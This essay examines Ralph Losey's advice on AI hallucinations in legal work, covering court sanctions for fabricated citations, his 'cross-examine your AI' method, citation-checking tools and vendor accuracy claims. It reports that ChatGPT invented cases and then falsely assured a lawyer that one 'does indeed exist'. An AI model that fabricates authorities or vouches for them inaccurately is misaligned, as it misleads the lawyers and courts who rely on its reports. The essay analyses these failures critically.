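Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group, decided in New Jersey in 2026, comes close to directly testing Losey's comparison between AI and a paralegal. The court spent months trying to establish whether AI had produced the false quotations in a brief, and concluded that a paralegal had. Above the Law's *It’s Not An AI Hallucination — It’s Lazy Editing Of A Human Paralegal* reports that a colleague had told the paralegal the brief needed decisions from the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. She kept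 quotations from other courts' decisions and attributed them to local cases.

Judge Evelyn Padin wrote that it was "not central" whether a person or a language model had made the errors, because the lawyer who files a brief must make sure it is accurate. Geoffrey Mott, who signed the brief, had read only the first draft. Padin ordered him to pay some of the other side's legal fees and take two courses, one of them on AI. She added that he might have avoided the payment if he had investigated promptly and given an accurate account. Instead, he and the paralegal had first blamed a former associate.

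Other judges have remained lenient. In late 2025 a judge imposed no formal sanctions after two hallucinated citations appeared in a trademark case, according to the ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. The associate who had drafted the filing took the blame, and his firm had taken steps to prevent a repeat. In May 2026 a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had misused AI to take a course and adopt new office procedures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). That August, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without properly reviewing them, because he understood how serious this was. She warned him that she might sanction him for another mistake in the case.

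Courts still treat some of these errors as innocent. They forgive lawyers who admit a mistake early and fully, as Losey advised, and tend to punish those who make excuses. In Johnson, the clearest exception, the lawyers admitted everything and still received some of the harshest penalties. Losey wrote his Iovino post before any of these later rulings, and *The Goblin in the Machine* names no court decisions.

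### What Losey blames developers for

In that article Losey does fault the companies that build the models. He attributes the goblin habit to "over-delegation", meaning that OpenAI let AI do too much of the training while the people in charge were not paying attention.

His other complaint is that lawyers cannot inspect the instructions a developer gives a model, which take priority over anything the user types. OpenAI, for example, used such an instruction to make Codex avoid goblins. Losey accepts that these instructions are necessary. A legal research tool should be instructed to protect confidential information and cite its sources. But if a model avoids certain conclusions or starts behaving differently after an update, a lawyer may not know why. When a model sorts thousands of documents to find those a client may lawfully withhold, a hidden instruction could affect the results without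 producing any obvious error.

The concern is reasonable, but it has little to do with the court cases described here. Those lawyers could have discovered that a case did not exist, or did not contain a quotation, without seeing a developer's instructions. Losey does not use the developers' failings to excuse lawyers. He tells them not to "outsource professional judgment" and wants a qualified person to be responsible for the final decision. He proposes no penalty or new legal duty for developers. A company may deserve blame for building a model that invents cases, but the lawyer who signs the brief, not the company, makes a promise to the judge about what it says.

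## How Losey would catch a false citation, and what he concludes about AI reliability

Losey set out his method in *Cross-Examine Your AI* in December 2025. He compares an AI program to two kinds of expert that American trial lawyers hire. A consulting expert advises the lawyers in private and can make mistakes or change his mind without harming the case, because the other side normally never hears about it. A testifying expert has to disclose his sources and defend his methods against the opposing lawyer. Losey wants lawyers to treat every AI answer as private advice. A lawyer who copies one into a brief or a letter to a client has "promoted" the program to testifying expert, even if he didn't mean to.

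This makes sense to lawyers, who already know how to prepare a witness. But unlike a human expert, a program doesn't take an oath or answer for its mistakes. The privacy is also less certain than Losey suggests. Schwartz's exchanges with ChatGPT became a public exhibit when he had to explain himself to the judge and attached them to his declaration.

Losey divides the work into three phases: prepare, interrogate and verify. The lawyer prepares by supplying the facts and asking a narrow question tied to a particular court and period. In Mata, that question might have been "Has any federal appeals court held that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's two-year limit?" The lawyer then interrogates the model about the answer's basis, uncertainties and consistency, and about the opposing argument, with questions such as "What do you not know that might affect this conclusion?"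 Finally, the lawyer verifies the answer outside the model, using a trusted database and the client's own records, and asks of each case, "Did this court really issue this opinion?"

### "Varghese" under cross-examination

"Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", the invented appeals court decision in Mata, is a fair test of the five techniques. Nobody put Losey's questions to ChatGPT in 2023, so the first four results in the table are guesses based on what Castel found in the fake opinion. Losey says judges ask lawyers the last question.

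| Technique | Sample question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | "List the elements, the leading cases, and the authorities you are relying on." | More invented cases |
| Uncertainty | "Which part of your reasoning is weakest?" | A warning or false reassurance |
| Opposing argument | "How would opposing counsel attack this reasoning?" | A good objection to the legal theory |
| Consistency | "Restate your answer using a different structure." | Contradictions that a careful reader might notice |
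| Verification | "Did you read the cases before citing them?" | The case turns out not to exist |

Asking for the basis could easily have made things worse, because a lawyer reassured by a list of sources would have trusted "Varghese" more. The text ChatGPT produced for "Varghese" already cited authorities, and six of them do not exist, at least under the citations given. For example, the citation for "Holliday v. Atlantic Capital" leads to Gibbs v. Maxwell House.

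Telling a model to argue for Avianca would have helped in a different way. ChatGPT first told Schwartz that the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was filed. Castel notes that courts have generally read the Montreal Convention as seeking uniform time limits across countries. The model's argument for Avianca might have included this point, which would have shown Schwartz that his theory was weak but not that the case was fake.

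Checking for consistency comes closer to catching the false citation. The text already contradicts itself about who is suing and which kind of bankruptcy the plaintiff filed for, so a second version might have varied even more. But the model might also have removed the contradictions when it restated the case.

Only looking up a citation can show whether the case is real. The citation for "Varghese" leads to J.D. v. Azar, from a different appeals court, and the docket number given for "Varghese" belongs to Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. Schwartz had looked for the case and found nothing, but he told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. That was a poor explanation, because the citation was to the Federal Reporter, which prints published decisions. In the last step of Losey's protocol, the lawyer decides what to adopt, revise or discard, so he would have to discard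 any case he can't find.

Even a good database needs careful reading. After the Mata ruling, Westlaw and Lexis initially included the full text of "Varghese" from the judge's appendix and added links to the cases it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that within a few days both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

### Do hallucinations collapse under questioning?

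Losey writes that hallucinations "collapse under even moderate questioning" and that AI "becomes accurate under pressure". His evidence is three hypothetical examples. In one, a program answers that an employee probably has no relevant emails, then reports that it was assuming a generic company structure. In another, it reports that it guessed the order of two meetings in a timeline. In the third, it rereads a contract and changes its answer about which paragraph governs termination.

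Losey wrote each example so that the program's answer to the first question reveals its mistake. None of the examples involves an invented case, where the lawyer would have no original to reread. Questioning is most likely to work in situations like the ones he chose, because the lawyer has company records or a contract to go back to.

In Mata, Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It answered that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases on Westlaw and LexisNexis. His May 25 affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing and been misled. On June 6 he swore that he had asked only after the judge's May 4 order, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

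Whenever Schwartz asked ChatGPT directly whether the invented case was real, it answered yes. This is only one exchange with an early model, and a yes-or-no question is cruder than anything Losey recommends. Newer models can be more likely to answer "I don't know". But pressing a model can also backfire, as it did for the consultants in the Harvard study.

The evidence for testing consistency is better. Kalai and colleagues reduced errors by having models withhold any answer that changed on a second attempt. This method doesn't require the model to flag its own errors, but it misses a false answer repeated on both attempts.

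Using several programs is not a reliable safeguard either. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in Noland v. Land of the Free. He had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs, and 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's law library blog (2025). 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* reports that he also used Claude, Gemini and Grok. It does not say what he used each program for, so the case is not evidence of how well one model checks another. The lawyer said he had not known that AI often invents sources and had not checked the quotations against more reliable sources. His opponents also missed the fabrications, and the court declined to award them legal fees.

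### Checking by lookup

Several research teams have tested programs that look up citations, mostly those in scientific papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) skips Losey's first four techniques and uses the fifth, comparing each reference with an index of real publications "rather than asking a model what it believes".

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, CiteTracer, which extracts the references from a paper, searches scholarly databases and the web, and compares details such as the title and authors. It sends unclear cases to specialized AI judges. CiteTracer correctly classified 97.1% of 2,450 synthetic test citations. It caught 97.1% of 957 real fabrications and missed about 28. Those fabrications came mostly or entirely from papers that conferences had rejected. The second set contained no genuine references, so it doesn't measure how often the system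 would wrongly flag one.

Citation checkers are known to flag real citations as fake. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, rechecked 225 citations that a lookup program had sorted into three groups of 75. It found that 8 of the citations classified as hallucinated were real, as were all of the "confirmed" ones and 71 of the "probable" ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five other tools and found that misread references and gaps in the databases limited all of them.

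A lawyer can check a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed fake can do far more harm, so a tool that flags too many citations is still useful. However, he may get used to dismissing its warnings. In Iovino, Guyer got such a warning from a Lexis tool and filed anyway.

The second model or program in these experiments had search results to work from, so the experiments support Losey's advice to verify but don't show that questioning alone removes false citations. Asking a model for the basis of its answer, or for the answer's weakest part, works only if its reply is accurate. The opposing argument comes from the same model and may contain the same errors. Testing consistency depends less on the model's account of itself, and checking an independent source doesn't depend on it at all.

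Verification depends on the person doing it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking.

Losey himself made a mistake at this step. In *AIs Debate and Discuss Losey's Last Article*, he described checking a video about his method that he had made with Google's NotebookLM. He found that it misstated Park v. Kim by saying that the appeal was dismissed because of invented cases. He corrected this by writing that the appeals court had upheld a dismissal "because of AI fabricated cases filed in the lower court", but that is also wrong, because the invented case appeared only in the appeal brief. He was right to distrust the video, but he also needed to check his correction against the court's opinion.

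### Earning trust by testing

In *The Goblin in the Machine*, Losey concludes more broadly that "fluency is not verification." He applies this to every vendor's models, though he accepts that some products are safer than others. He wants lawyers to keep using AI but to trust it only as far as testing justifies, which he calls "earned trust".

Losey models this on technology-assisted review, the use of machine learning to find relevant documents in a lawsuit. He writes that lawyers accept the results when the process is "reasonable, validated, documented, and proportionate", not because somebody calls the software intelligent.

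To see how validation by sampling can work, suppose a review finds 4,500 relevant documents and sets aside 100,000 as irrelevant. Lawyers read a random 1,000 of the rejected documents and find five that are relevant. That suggests the review missed about 500, so it found roughly 90% of the relevant documents. The two sides now have an estimate to argue about, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

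Losey wants similar discipline for generative AI. He asks whether lawyers can trace an answer to its sources and repeat the process if someone challenges it, and whether they recorded the model version, the prompts and the review procedures. In his view, lawyers should also ask vendors how they measure hallucination and what changes when they update the model.

The comparison is limited because a document review can miss some documents and still be acceptable, while one invented case can get a lawyer sanctioned. If a tool invents one citation in a hundred, and its errors are independent, about 26% of briefs with thirty citations will contain at least one fake. If a brief has one fake among its thirty citations, a lawyer who checks five of them has a one-in-six chance of catching it. Losey recommends sampling for document review, but he avoids this problem in legal research by telling lawyers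 to check every case and quotation.

He applies the same standard to broader claims. He says lawyers should not vaguely describe a tool to judges and regulators as "aligned", "safe" or "accurate" without evidence. They should ask what was tested, how and under what conditions. "Aligned" usually means that a system behaves as people intend, which is much harder to check than whether a case exists.

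### Is the cure technical?

Losey ended his 2025 article by saying that the cure for hallucinations "is not technical" but lies in skeptical reasoning. Five months later he recommended retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of sources before it answers, along with source-grounded workflows and audit trails. He does not comment on this change to technical measures. The two positions are partly compatible, because the 2025 method already ends with a database check and the 2026 advice still requires a lawyer to check the result, but "not technical" understates what better tools can do.

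The best-known test of retrieval tools for lawyers is the Stanford and Yale study that Guyer and Adams quoted in Iovino. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, the researchers asked commercial tools more than 200 legal questions in 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and hallucinated on more than one in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about a third. Both hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search.

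The researchers counted any incorrect information, or any false claim that a source supports a point, so these rates include more than invented cases. For example, when asked about opinions by Judge Luther Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by another judge.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests had found lower rates. LexisNexis said it promised real linked citations, not perfection. Michael Berman, the lawyer who wrote the LLRX article, warns that the vendors have updated their products since the study and that it did not cover CoCounsel, the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters now sells with Westlaw.

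CoCounsel has since become the subject of a dispute. Casetext, which developed it before Thomson Reuters bought the firm, said in 2023 that CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters says in *Responsible AI in courts* that its answers are "grounded ONLY in our trusted content", and in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* it claims accuracy of at least 95% for AI built on curated legal databases, compared with 60% to 70% for public AI.

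In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found false quotations in two briefs that Steven Howe had drafted with CoCounsel. Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence in a drug case. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

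The problem citations referred to real cases, but three quotations appeared in none of them. The briefs also misstated two earlier decisions, claiming that one had reversed an increased sentence when it had upheld the sentence. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court wrote that the existence of the cited cases "does not absolve him". It removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

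The court did not test CoCounsel, and one lawyer's briefs can't establish how often it makes such errors. They don't disprove the 95% figure either, since it allows for up to one wrong answer in twenty. But Howe's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that every answer rests only on trusted content. Thomson Reuters would need to publish its test questions and error counts to meet Losey's standard.

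In the summer of 2026, Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt CoCounsel that links every citation to its source, and called it "fiduciary-grade". The law firm Steptoe welcomed the design in *The Weekly Inference*, but pointed out that a link does not show that the source supports the sentence. Courts are already seeing this kind of error. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's February 2026 statement that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law.

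Some lawyers also misunderstand what their tools do. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose AI-assisted filings cited nonexistent cases. She had wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. 404 Media reports that a Louisiana lawyer told a court she had mistakenly relied on Westlaw's AI-assisted research to verify citations that turned out to be false. She could not produce the research history because the lawyer who had generated the citations was suspended from practice. The records Losey recommends might have shown whether Westlaw was to blame.
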